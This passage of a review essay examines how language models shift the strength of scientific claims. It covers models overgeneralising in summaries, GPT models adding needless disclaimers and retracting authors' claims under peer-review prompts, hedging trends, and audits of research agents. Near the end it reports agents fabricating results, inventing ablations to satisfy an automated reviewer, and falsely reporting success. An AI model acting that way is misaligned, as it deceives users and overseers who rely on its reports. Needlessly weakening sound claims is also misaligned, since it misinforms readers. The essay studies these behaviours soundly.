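The rest of Grawitch's objection is less convincing. The models' summaries were also more likely to be generalized than the full articles (odds ratio 6.72), which include the Discussion sections he has in mind. How well this answers him depends on how the coders treated those sections, which the paper doesn't explain. The Journal Watch comparison is better evidence against him, because those texts are summaries too. Specialists wrote them, and they weren't significantly more likely to be generalized than the articles they summarized,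 so a useful summary doesn't have to generalize.

The specialists knew they were writing for doctors, whereas the models weren't given an audience. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, for example, might exaggerate more than Journal Watch does. The result is therefore evidence that several popular models of early 2025 broadened clinical findings more than careful specialists did. It doesn't show whether they did so more than people in general, or how often the broader claim was wrong.

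Even a correct generalization can leave the reader worse informed. Suppose everyone in the invented drug study was over 65, and a summary reads "the drug lowers relapse". The claim may also be true of younger patients. But a doctor with a 30-year-old patient would want to know that the study included nobody of that age, and the summary gives her no reason to check. A summary can interpret a finding, as Grawitch wants, and still mention who was in the study.

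## The case that recent models qualify too much

Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested made findings sound more certain, and most of those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested made them broader. Recent GPT models can instead qualify too much. Liao and colleagues found that when a researcher asks one of them to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, it often adds doubts that weren't in the original and sometimes withdraws claims. They call this defensive writing and test two possible explanations, that the model is correcting overstated results and that it is trying to preempt a reviewer's objections.

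### Revising paragraphs from before ChatGPT

The 77 paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers, in versions that predate ChatGPT, so the wording was the authors' own. Each paragraph compared the work with earlier research, listed its contributions, analysed its results or discussed what they meant. In the main prompt, the user said they were submitting to a top conference and asked the model to revise the paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review". The prompt included no other part of the paper.

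Each of twelve models revised every paragraph once. The table gives the number of ungrounded qualifications (restrictions or doubts that the original paragraph does not support) per 100 words. The last column counts only sentences about what the results do not show or how people should not interpret them.

| Writer | Request to polish | Request to withstand peer review | "Not shown" statements under peer review |
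|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
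| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The authors' original text had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had about seven times that rate under the peer-review prompt, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, had more than 20 times. In paragraphs that analysed results, Astra's rate was 1.30, or about one every 77 words. Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims (38 of 482) and weakened or narrowed another 38%.

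Most of Astra's increase came from "not shown" statements. Phrases such as "in the evaluated settings" increased much less, and they are easier to defend because they can fairly describe what the authors tested.

Results differ a lot between companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed close to the originals, while Grok 4.7 came close to GPT-5.5. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the GPT models from 5.1 onwards used high reasoning effort and the other companies' models used their default settings. But extra reasoning can't explain most of the gap, because in a later experiment with a very similar prompt, Opus 5.5 used extended thinking and still had a rate of only 0.11, compared with 0.72 for Astra.

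The changes vary in quality. One paper introduced ALTI, a method for estimating which input words a language model relied on. It explained one result by saying that the datasets involved were simpler, which made the important words easier to find. GPT-5.5 added only a phrase limiting the comparison to "the evaluated configurations". GPT-6 Astra retracted the explanation because the comparison had not separated input length from other differences between the datasets.

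That is a reasonable scientific objection, but other additions seem pointless. A paper on simultaneous translation described a program that used a threshold to decide when it had received enough of a sentence to start translating. Astra added that the threshold was not "a guarantee that sufficient information has been received". A third paper cited studies in which 30–50% of summaries of a certain kind contained unsupported facts. Astra removed the percentage and added that an unsupported fact isn't necessarily false. These changes made the paragraph more cautious but less informative, because the percentage was the evidence.

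### Writing from a list of results

Liao and colleagues also had models write paragraphs from scratch, because models might add qualifications only when a request to revise suggests that something is wrong with the text. The models worked from an evidence sheet for each of 16 papers. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, had compiled the sheets from the papers' methods, results and comparisons with earlier work, with instructions to include unfavourable results and leave out the authors' interpretations and words such as "novel" or "superior".

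The prompt for this task mentioned a top conference but not peer review, and GPT-6 Astra still added ungrounded qualifications. So the model overqualifies even when it has no one else's claims to criticise. Liao and colleagues suggest that it does so here because it has to draw the conclusions itself.

But the authors' own discussion paragraphs also scored high on this measure, so it is harder to call these qualifications excessive. A model doesn't have all the information the authors have about a study, but it may correctly guess that the study has limitations nobody listed.

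### What the user asks for

The same model can be faithful or very defensive depending on the request. Liao and colleagues compared nine prompts, and the table shows their effect on the authors' claims. The last seven prompts said that the paragraph was part of a conference submission. The researchers do not give Opus 5.5's figures for the last two prompts.

| Request | Astra softened | Astra retracted | Opus 5.5 softened | Opus 5.5 retracted |
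|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Polish for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Polish for a conference | 11% | 0.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% | 14% | 0.6% |
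| Be scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | – | – |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | – | – |

When asked only to polish, Astra retracted almost nothing, even for a conference submission. A request to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the largest effect. Under that prompt, at least 57 of Astra's 72 revisions and at least 23 of Claude Opus 5.5's 68 contained an ungrounded qualification.

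Astra seems to retract claims mostly when the user asks it to check them, whether or not the request mentions a reviewer. A request to maximise the chances of acceptance led to very few retractions, which would be surprising if Astra were simply trying to please reviewers. A warning that the reviewers were harsh made no difference. When asked for scientific accuracy, Astra added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, not far below the 0.77 in a repeat of the peer-review prompt. The accuracy prompt also mentioned the conference, though, so Astra may still have anticipated review. Liao and colleagues conclude that anticipated review is the strongest trigger they found but not the only one.

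The last prompt in the table lets a model strengthen claims as well as weaken them. It halved Astra's ungrounded qualifications, to 0.39, and its retractions, but Astra softened almost as many claims as before. One reason may be that Astra saw only one paragraph. If it assumed that the paragraph contained all the evidence, most claims would have looked too strong. GPT-5.5 didn't improve. Its rate was 0.24, compared with 0.20 for peer review, but this difference means little because repeating the peer-review prompt had changed the rate by 0.05.

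Softening is also less new than retraction. When asked for text that would withstand peer review, GPT-4o softened 18% of claims, although it added almost no ungrounded qualifications, and GPT-5.2 softened 22%. Astra's 33% continues that trend, but neither older model retracted more than 0.2% of claims under the same prompt.

### Three rounds of criticism

Some researchers ask a chatbot to criticise a draft, then ask it to fix the problems. Liao and colleagues simulated three rounds of this. In each round, they first prompted the model for a numbered list of the paragraph's weaknesses, then prompted it to revise the paragraph in response without adding new results, analyses or citations.

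After one round of revision, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims. In one case, the authors wrote that their network "has better stability properties", and the revised text read "we therefore do not claim" that it does. The two older models almost never retracted a claim in a single revision, and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted only 1.2% of claims.

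By the third round of revision, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra averaged 5.2 ungrounded qualifications per paragraph, GPT-5.5 averaged 3.8 and Opus 5.5 averaged 2.2. The original paragraphs had about one such qualification in every 20 paragraphs. The revised paragraphs were two to three times as long as the originals, yet 24% to 30% of the original claims were missing entirely. The researchers read 12 of the missing claims and found that disclaimers had replaced about a third of them. About half were lost when the model turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope. When the models did three rounds of polishing instead, they averaged at most 0.1 ungrounded qualifications per paragraph.

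This experiment's design partly forces models to add qualifications. If a reviewer complains that a claim lacks evidence, a human author can run another experiment or point to a result elsewhere in the paper. The models could do neither, so they had to narrow the claim, withdraw it or ignore the comment. But Opus 5.5 had the same restrictions and retracted about a tenth as many claims as the least defensive GPT model.

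### Whether the caution was justified

A retraction is an improvement if the original claim was wrong. To test whether these retractions were improvements, Liao and colleagues had two PhD students read the full papers and judge 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions under the prompt about a reviewer's likely concerns. The sample included all 46 claims that the model judge had marked as retracted and 12 that Astra had kept or softened. The students worked independently and didn't know which model or prompt had produced the revisions.

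Both students found that Astra had changed 48 of the 58 claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and on the other 10 they disagreed or gave another verdict. The table divides the 48 changes by how well the paper supported the original claim. An interpretation explains a result in a way that the paper's data neither confirm nor refute.

| Original claim, according to both students | Changes | Both: warranted | Both: unnecessary |
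|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Supported | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other, or no agreement | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The students were stricter than the model judge about what counts as a retraction, and agreed on only 18. Eight were of overstated or contradicted claims, eight were of interpretations, and none were of supported claims. Both students judged 13 of the 18 warranted, including the retraction of the ALTI explanation, and only one unnecessary.

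The mistakes are understandable because Astra could see so little of the papers. One paper compared summaries written for the general public and claimed that those from the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more. Astra wrote that authorship and length alone do not establish this, but the paper also reported readability scores that did. The same problem arises when a user pastes a single paragraph into a chatbot.

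The students also judged 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 by Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. Both students found 36 of them redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification is true but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

These results support both explanations, each for different parts of the text. The retractions mostly withdrew claims that went beyond the evidence, which fits the idea that Astra corrects authors, but most of the added qualifications corrected nothing. In the invented drug study, changing "the drug lowers relapse" to "patients on the drug relapsed less often" would be a correction, since the study was observational. If the paper already contained the second sentence, adding that "this does not establish that the drug prevents relapse" would only repeat an already clear limit. Four human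 readers also found Astra's more defensive revisions harder to read.

A redundant sentence can still be useful to some readers, since a journalist who reads one paragraph needs more warnings than a computer science PhD student with the full paper at hand. The 60 sentences were also not a random sample. "Not shown" statements made up 16 of Astra's 36 sentences (44%), but about 70% of its ungrounded qualifications under the main peer-review prompt. The share of redundant sentences among everything Astra added could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

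The check on claims also barely covers softening, the most common change. Under this prompt Astra softened about a third of the 482 claims, roughly 160, and the students saw at most 12 of those, so it is unknown whether most of the softening was justified. It is also unclear how well Astra selects claims to retract, because nobody has measured how many of the other claims were overstated. If many were, a model that retracted claims at random would often be right too.

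An automated check gave a less favourable result. A model judge compared every claim with the paper's evidence sheet and labelled 30% of the claims that Astra had retracted under this prompt as supported. The researchers draw no conclusions from these labels, because two other PhD students had agreed with none of the 12 "overstated" labels in a sample. But they had agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels, which are the ones that suggest Astra retracted claims it should have kept. The students who read the full papers had much better information than the judge, so their verdict deserves more weight, but the automated result is a reason to doubt that their finding of no such retractions is exact.

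### How reliable the rates are

The model judge probably counted too many retractions, since the two students found many fewer. By the students' stricter standard, Astra may have retracted about 3% to 5% of the authors' claims under the main peer-review prompt, rather than 7.9%. Even that lower rate is far higher than any other model's.

All the paragraphs were also in English and from computer science, where authors may overstate different things than they do in medicine. Liao and colleagues haven't tested other fields or whole papers.

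Some evidence suggests that the habit extends beyond scientific papers. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words. The reports contained 59 new defensive statements, an average of more than two each. One draft set a target of cutting the average processing time from 14 days to five. When expanding it, the model added that delivering the technology would not by itself demonstrate that the project had met its objectives, although nobody had claimed that it would.

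Chang's definition is broader than Liao and colleagues', because it also counts needless repetition of limits the draft had already stated. The prompt asked for a "rigorous" report for a supervisor, which may have encouraged caution, and a single model assessed the results, and no human checked its work. The numbers are therefore rough, but the example is the same kind of unprompted denial that Astra added to scientific papers.

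OpenAI also appears to have noticed something similar. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, suggests prompts to counter behaviour that the company observed in GPT-6 Astra. These include instructions not to add unsolicited disclaimers about hypothetical risks, and to avoid vague qualifiers and contrasts with alternatives that the user never raised. The advice is about the model's general behaviour and writing style, and OpenAI doesn't report how common these habits are, so it is only weak evidence that models qualify scientific findings too much.

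### Whether the same models also strengthen claims

Liao and colleagues had their model judge record when a revision strengthened a claim, but they do not report how often this happened. Their rules would also have hidden some cases, because when a revision changed a claim in two ways, the judge recorded only one, and weakening or narrowing took priority over strengthening. A revision that changed "may improve accuracy" to "improves accuracy on the tested datasets" would therefore count as softened, even though it sounds more certain.

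This omission matters most for polishing, which is closer to the paraphrasing that Belem and colleagues studied. The rate of ungrounded qualifications counts only additions, so the near-zero figures for polishing show that models rarely added doubts, but the models may still have changed the strength of the claims in other ways.

*Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which two models, one of them GPT-4o mini, were asked to make invented, suitably hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a top journal. All 45 revisions departed from the evidence, and GPT-4o mini alone added 54 superlatives. But asking for "compelling" prose is close to asking for stronger claims. Liao and colleagues asked for polishing without that word, so their models may have strengthened claims much less often.

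The findings on GPT models conflict less than they seem to. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 already leaned towards caution with scientific findings but towards certainty with radiology sentences, so a general shift towards caution in GPT models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet tested Astra on those radiology sentences or counted how many claims it strengthens when it polishes a paper.

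## The case for judging claims by the evidence and not by the source's wording

Suppose the conclusion of the invented drug study had read "The drug lowers relapse", with no hedge. A model that repeats this sentence does well on every measure described so far. Its summary is as certain as the source, can't count as an overgeneralization because the source was already a generic, and adds no ungrounded qualifications. But the study was observational and covered only 1,200 patients, so the sentence claims too much, in the summary as well as in the paper. "The drug may have lowered relapse in these patients" would be closer to the evidence but would count as less faithful.

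Some researchers therefore compare claims with the evidence instead of the source's wording. The two standards give the same result whenever a paper words its claims well, so how much the choice matters depends on how often papers overstate their findings. The PhD students judged most of GPT-6 Astra's retractions warranted, but they saw mainly claims that Astra had picked out, so their verdicts don't show how common overstatement is. Two studies from 2026 looked at published papers more broadly. One compared the sections of each paper with one another, and the other compared individual claims with the results behind them.

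### Abstracts and discussions

Paywalls and copyright keep many full papers away from language models, so a model may have access only to a paper's abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether this could mislead a model about how sure the authors were. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the full text of articles from eight MDPI journals in fields from agronomy to the humanities. He asked it to name each article's main result, then rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,000 of the 34,000 articles received all three ratings. Thelwall left out the others, some of which had no separate discussion or conclusions.

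In six of the eight journals, the model rated the discussion the least confident section. The most confident section was the abstract in some of them, such as *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and the conclusions in others. Most of these differences were statistically significant, but even a small difference can be significant with more than a thousand articles from each of the six journals. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections received similar ratings.

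A model that reproduced such an abstract exactly would state the findings more confidently than the authors do in their discussion. Thelwall calls this a weak hallucination, because the model states no false fact but misrepresents how strong the evidence is. His result also complicates Grawitch's objection to the 2025 study of overgeneralization, that abstracts are deliberately narrow and authors generalize in the discussion. They could both be right, since a discussion can apply a finding to more people while expressing more doubt about it, but the abstract would then be more cautious only about whom the finding applies to.

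Thelwall used a single model and deliberately omitted human checks. He reasons that only the model's reading matters, because the model passes the finding on to users. That is fair for his question, but it doesn't establish whether people or other models would find the same difference.

The model also saw all three sections at once. It may have rated discussions lower because it had learned to associate them with caution, and a model given only an abstract could not compare sections. A more direct test would give the abstract to one copy of a model and the full paper to another, then compare their summaries. Even a clear difference between the summaries would not show which section matches the data, since some discussions may hedge too much.

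### Checking claims against a paper's own results

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, compared claims with the evidence directly. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two conferences with public peer reviews. To avoid disputed cases, they used only papers that had received the same overall score from every reviewer. A panel of eight language models then did most of the work:

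1. The models vote on whether each sentence in the abstract and introduction states one of the paper's own contributions.
2. For each of these claims, they pick out the sentences, tables and figures in the body of the paper that support it, again by majority vote.
3. Each model scores the claim against this evidence, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one.
4. Each model scores the claim again with a peer review to hand, once for every review of the paper.
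5. For the claims used in testing, the average of all these scores becomes the reference score.

Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise rated 30 of the claims on a five-point scale, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. This measures how well the models matched people, not how far experts agree with each other about overstatement. Thirty claims is also a small sample for validating more than 10,000. The evaluators worked from evidence that the models had selected, so if the models missed a supporting table, a sound claim would have looked overstated to both the models and the evaluators.

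The peer reviews changed the scores very little. They raised the average by 0.028, and scores with and without reviews correlated at 0.79. Reviews tended to raise low scores and lower high ones. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but a second round of noisy scoring would also move extreme scores towards the middle.

The researchers then trained small models to predict the reference score from a claim and its evidence. They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the predictions match the reference scores exactly, and it falls when the predictions are in the wrong order or consistently too high or too low.

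| Model | Concordance | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no extra training | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.323 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 |

The trained model beat much larger untrained ones, and it did better when it was given the papers' figures and tables as images. But an average error of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too large to separate a well-stated claim from a slightly overstated one. The reference scores also come from a panel of models, so the training mostly taught a small model to imitate the panel.

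In a small demonstration, the researchers took a claim from a paper on how language models represent sentences and reworded it several times, keeping the evidence the same. The trained model gave a score of 0.1 to the version beginning "Our observations suggest" and 0.85 to the one beginning "We formally prove". That order is correct, because the paper contained experiments but no proof, but a program that only penalised strong words would produce it too. A more informative test would be to keep "We formally prove" and add a proof to the evidence, to see whether the score falls.

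Another of their results is a problem for anyone who measures overstatement by counting words. The more overstated claims contained more words like "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely", but slightly fewer verbs like "show", "demonstrate" and "verify". This makes sense because "show" refers the reader to evidence. "We show that the drug lowered relapse in these patients" at least indicates that somebody studied the question, while "The drug will completely prevent relapse" claims far more and mentions no study. Someone counting "show" and "demonstrate" would rate the second sentence as more modest.

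The decline in these verbs was slight, and the finding depends on the models' scores being right. But it weakens an inference from *SciZoom*, which found that the frequency of assertive words in machine-learning abstracts had barely changed since 2022. *SciZoom* counted only verbs such as "show", "demonstrate" and "prove", so overstatement could have grown without affecting the count.

### Which claims the evidence permits

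*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding how strong a claim the evidence allows. Li developed it for research done with AI, including papers written by automated systems, but the logic applies equally to human authors. The framework is conceptual, and Li has not tested whether it improves writing.

A claim in this framework has four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (the people and settings it covers) and a status such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Each claim requires a certain amount and kind of evidence. If the available evidence meets the requirement, it "licenses" the claim. This is different from the claim being true, because a true claim may not have enough evidence yet. Evidence that licenses a claim also licenses every weaker version of it. Calibrating a claim then means finding the strongest licensed claims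 that are no stronger than the original:

calibrated claims = the strongest claims that are both (a) no stronger than the original and (b) licensed by the evidence

The table applies this to the invented drug study, starting from the authors' sentence "The drug lowers relapse."

| Claim | Licensed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In this study, patients on the drug relapsed less often. | Yes | The researchers counted the relapses. |
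| The drug may have lowered relapse in these patients. | Yes | The data fit this cause, along with others. |
| The drug lowered relapse in these patients. | No | Doctors may have given the drug to healthier patients. |
| The drug lowers relapse. | No | The study established neither the cause nor the effect in other patients. |

Neither of the two licensed claims is stronger than the other. The observation is firm but doesn't mention a cause, while the "may" sentence mentions a cause only as a possibility. Li allows that calibration can produce several claims, and that the writer chooses one to suit the reader. Two careful summaries of the same study can therefore differ, and a method that compares both with a single source sentence would count at least one as wrong.

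Li also provides a ladder of seven levels, from a hypothesis (L0) to a finding ready for practical use (L6). L3 requires independent replication, and L4, a causal claim, requires an intervention such as a randomised trial. A second observational study could take the drug finding to L3, but if doctors in both studies gave the drug to healthier patients, the causal claim would be no better supported. Li describes the ladder as a template that each field has to adapt, and medicine would clearly need to do so.

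The framework's most useful idea for summaries is the distinction between the literal claim, which a sentence states, and the implied claim, which readers take from the title, the figures or the press release. Suppose the drug paper reports only that patients on the drug relapsed less often, but its title is "Preventing relapse with a common drug". The evidence supports the literal claim but not the implied claim that the drug prevents relapse. A model could preserve every sentence of the abstract and still mislead readers by repeating the title.

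One of Li's real examples is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that many people credited with discovering 43 new materials. Li's calibrated version, which reflects a correction and further discussion, is that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and characterise target compounds. Whether any of them are new materials depends on checks by independent experts. A faithful paraphrase of the popular version would have kept the word "discovered".

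To prevent such misreadings, Li wants every scientific output to state the claim that the evidence supports and also name a stronger claim that it does not support. For the drug study, the output might add, "This does not establish that the drug prevents relapse." But Liao and colleagues count such sentences as ungrounded qualifications. This one would be worth including once if the title suggests that the drug prevents relapse. A model that added one to every claim would produce text much like GPT-6 Astra's most defensive output.

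Without new evidence, Li's procedure can also only weaken a claim, not strengthen it. If several large randomised trials had found the same clear effect and the authors still wrote that the drug "may" lower relapse, the procedure would keep "may", even though the claim would be weaker than the evidence supports. A standard based on evidence should correct understatement as well as overstatement. By that standard, some of the stronger wordings that models produced in Belem and colleagues' experiments may have been improvements, though the models could not have inferred this from one sentence.

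### How scientists' own hedging has changed

Papers are also a difficult standard because their wording changes over time. Yao, Wei and Wang's *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (2023) traced hedges in more than 2,600 research articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. The rate for about 50 hedging terms fell by 42%, according to OncoDaily's *Bold Claims and Lost Nuances* (2023).

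A decline in hedging may reflect stronger evidence rather than more overstatement. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested that authors may hedge less because editors now ask for more supporting information. She also noted that the study covered only one article format, which the journal used to reserve for a few landmark papers that may have been especially hedged. Wei, one of the researchers, said that the study does not show what caused the decline.

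Studies that continue past 2022 give mixed results. *SciZoom* found the 22.8% fall in machine-learning and language-processing abstracts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) also found a decline. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging fell in three collections of preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) and rose in a fourth. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, and found almost no change over 44 years.

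| Texts | Comparison | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Research articles in *Science* | 1997 and 2021 | 115.8 to 67.4 per 10,000 words |
| Machine-learning and language-processing abstracts | Before and after ChatGPT | 18.8 to 14.5 per 10,000 words |
| CHI papers | 1982 and 2026 | 98 to 100 per 10,000 words |
| Civil and environmental engineering abstracts | From about 2024 | Fell |
| Preprint abstracts in AI, quantitative biology and statistics | Before and after ChatGPT | Fell |
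| Preprint abstracts in medicine | Before and after ChatGPT | Rose |

The rates in different rows are not comparable, because each study used its own list of words and some counted only abstracts.

At CHI, too, hedges are only part of how strongly papers state their claims. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, hedging hardly changed, but boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4 per 10,000 words, a larger rise than between any earlier pair of neighbouring three-year periods. CHI papers may therefore have become more assertive without losing their hedges. But the boosters that Kosch and colleagues counted include "show" and "demonstrate", the same kind of verb that was slightly rarer in the most overstated claims in *RIGOURATE*.

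### How much of the change comes from language models

Language models cannot have been the original cause. The decline in *Science* came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some changes at CHI, such as longer words, began around 2021 or 2022, and Kosch and colleagues treat 2024 as the first year in which CHI authors could have used these tools widely. They conclude that models accelerated an existing trend.

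Hedging in machine-learning abstracts fell fast enough to suggest that something new happened. In *Science*, hedging fell an average of 2.2% a year. At that rate, it would fall about 6.5% in three years, roughly the time between the midpoints of the two periods in *SciZoom*. Hedging in the abstracts *SciZoom* covers fell 22.8% over that time. This comparison is rough because the two fields may have had different trends. *SciZoom* compares one period before ChatGPT with one after it, so it can't show whether hedging was already falling. Hedging fell at both NeurIPS (31.1%) and ICLR (20.7%), so a changing mix of conferences doesn't explain the decline.

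Whether models could have caused the whole decline depends on how many authors used them. *SciZoom* cites an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose that this share applied to the whole period after ChatGPT, and that all other abstracts kept the old rate of 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words. To bring the overall average down to 1.45, the modified abstracts would have needed this rate:

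1.88 − (1.88 − 1.45) ÷ 0.225 = −0.03

The rate cannot be negative, so even deleting every hedge from those abstracts would not have been quite enough. If models had modified half of all abstracts, the required rate would be 1.02, a cut of 46%. Models may well have edited that many, since machine-learning researchers probably use them more than other computer scientists do, and the estimate leaves out light edits. If they did not, people must also have started to hedge less in their own writing.

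The engineering study provides the most direct evidence that models contribute to the decline in hedging. Hedging fell mostly in abstracts that the researchers had classified as likely to show a model's influence. It fell less in the others, which they suggest may include some model-assisted abstracts that the classification missed. Comparing abstracts from the same years accounts for changes that affected all authors equally, but the authors who adopted these tools may have hedged less to begin with. Following the same authors from before they used a model would help separate the two explanations.

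Both hedging and expressions of certainty increased in the medical preprints, which is harder to explain if models simply remove hedges. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* concludes that there was no universal shift towards assertiveness. Marker words suggest that many CHI authors used models. "Delve", a word early chatbots used often, became about nine times as common at CHI between 2022 and 2024, but hedging stayed level. Models probably reduced hedging in some fields, but nobody has measured how much of the decline they caused.

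This also affects how researchers should test models. If a chatbot removed the hedges from an abstract before publication, a model that later summarises it has fewer hedges to drop and will look more faithful. The abstracts Belem and colleagues used and the paragraphs Liao and colleagues used avoid this problem because they predate ChatGPT. The same model could score better on papers from 2026.

### What a model can judge from one paragraph

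An obvious objection is that a model can't compare a claim with evidence it hasn't seen. The panel in *RIGOURATE* searched each paper's whole body, including tables and figures, but its scores agreed only moderately with people's. Someone who pastes one paragraph into a chatbot provides almost none of that material. The claim's wording doesn't help either, because "The drug lowers relapse" may be a fair summary of several large randomised trials or a serious overstatement of one observational study. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about *eLife*'s summaries is an example.

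A model without the evidence has to judge a claim by what it already believes about the subject. This would bias it against surprising findings, and readers could no longer tell what the authors had claimed. The model could instead tone down every claim a little, assuming that papers usually overstate. That might bring the average claim closer to the evidence, but it would also misstate every finding the authors had worded correctly.

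When a model has only a paragraph of a paper, the authors' wording is usually its best guide to the evidence, because the authors have the data and the model doesn't. The model should therefore keep that wording, even though some of the claims it passes on will be too strong. It can attribute a claim without weakening it, as in "the authors conclude that the drug lowers relapse". A model that has the full paper is in a better position to object, but it should do so openly. "The authors conclude that the drug lowers relapse, but the study was observational" gives the reader both the claim and the reason to doubt it.

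## Do models overstate results when they write them up themselves?

A model that writes up new results can't fall back on the authors' wording when it can't tell how strong the evidence is, as a model summarising a paper can. Models write up new results in automated research systems, where they work as agents that propose an idea, write and run the code for an experiment, and then write a paper about it. Liao and colleagues imitated the last step by having models write paragraphs from evidence sheets, but people had designed and run the experiments behind the sheets. Other researchers have audited papers that came almost entirely from automated systems and found serious faults, but few of them measured how strongly the papers stated their results.

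### Invented evidence and overstated evidence

Suppose an agent wrote up the study of 1,200 patients and invented a follow-up on 400 more. Softer wording wouldn't fix this, since "our follow-up suggests" is just as false as "our follow-up shows". If the agent instead reported the real data correctly but concluded that the drug prevents relapse, it would be overstating real evidence. A careful reader can catch that overstatement by comparing the conclusion with the methods, but catching an invented follow-up usually requires the original records.

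Most of the high rates reported in this literature concern invented or incorrect evidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by research agents, summarises several earlier audits. In one, coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Another found 114 integrity failures, most of them due to work the agents never did or numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a 77% mismatch rate between papers by one agent, Kimi Code, and the files behind them.

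These figures don't measure how often agents overstate results, because an agent can put a made-up number in a cautious sentence. The same audit found that another agent, OpenAI's Codex, often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. These modestly framed papers contained less fabrication but also less evidence.

Agents can also exaggerate what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents faced broken tools or missing files, hid the problem and reported success. A false claim such as "I ran all the tests" is a serious fault, but it is about the agent's work rather than a study's findings, and an agent that makes it could still word every finding modestly.

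### Overread figures and missing experiments

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe invented content and overstatements in papers written by a system they built. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code, changes the method until it beats the original, and writes a paper about the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 did the coding and most of the writing. The system wrote six papers from each of three published ones, and the researchers chose the best of each six and checked it against the code and results.

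At least two of the three chosen papers reported findings that were not evident in their figures. At least two described secondary experiments that never took place, although the writing agent had been instructed not to include any. The main results were real. The invented experiments were in the parts that analyse why a method works, where even an expert reviewer might miss them.

During development, the researchers also saw the agent exaggerate how well a method worked when describing a figure. When the method did better in a table, the agent sometimes added a plausible explanation that had no basis in the results. These are clear cases of real evidence described too strongly, but Miyai and colleagues do not count them. Three hand-picked papers would be too few for a reliable rate, and the selection probably made the system look better. Two of the rejected attempts contained more false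 numbers and claims than the chosen paper on the same topic, even though an automated reviewer scored them higher.

Criticism from an automated reviewer could also lead the agent to invent evidence. When the reviewer complained of too few ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to measure its contribution), the agent often made some up, and the paper's score improved. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, recent GPT models responded to criticism by withdrawing or qualifying claims. Together, the studies show that a model that can't answer an objection with new data may either invent evidence or weaken its claims too much. Because the studies used different models and instructions, they don't show that one company's models are more prone to either error.

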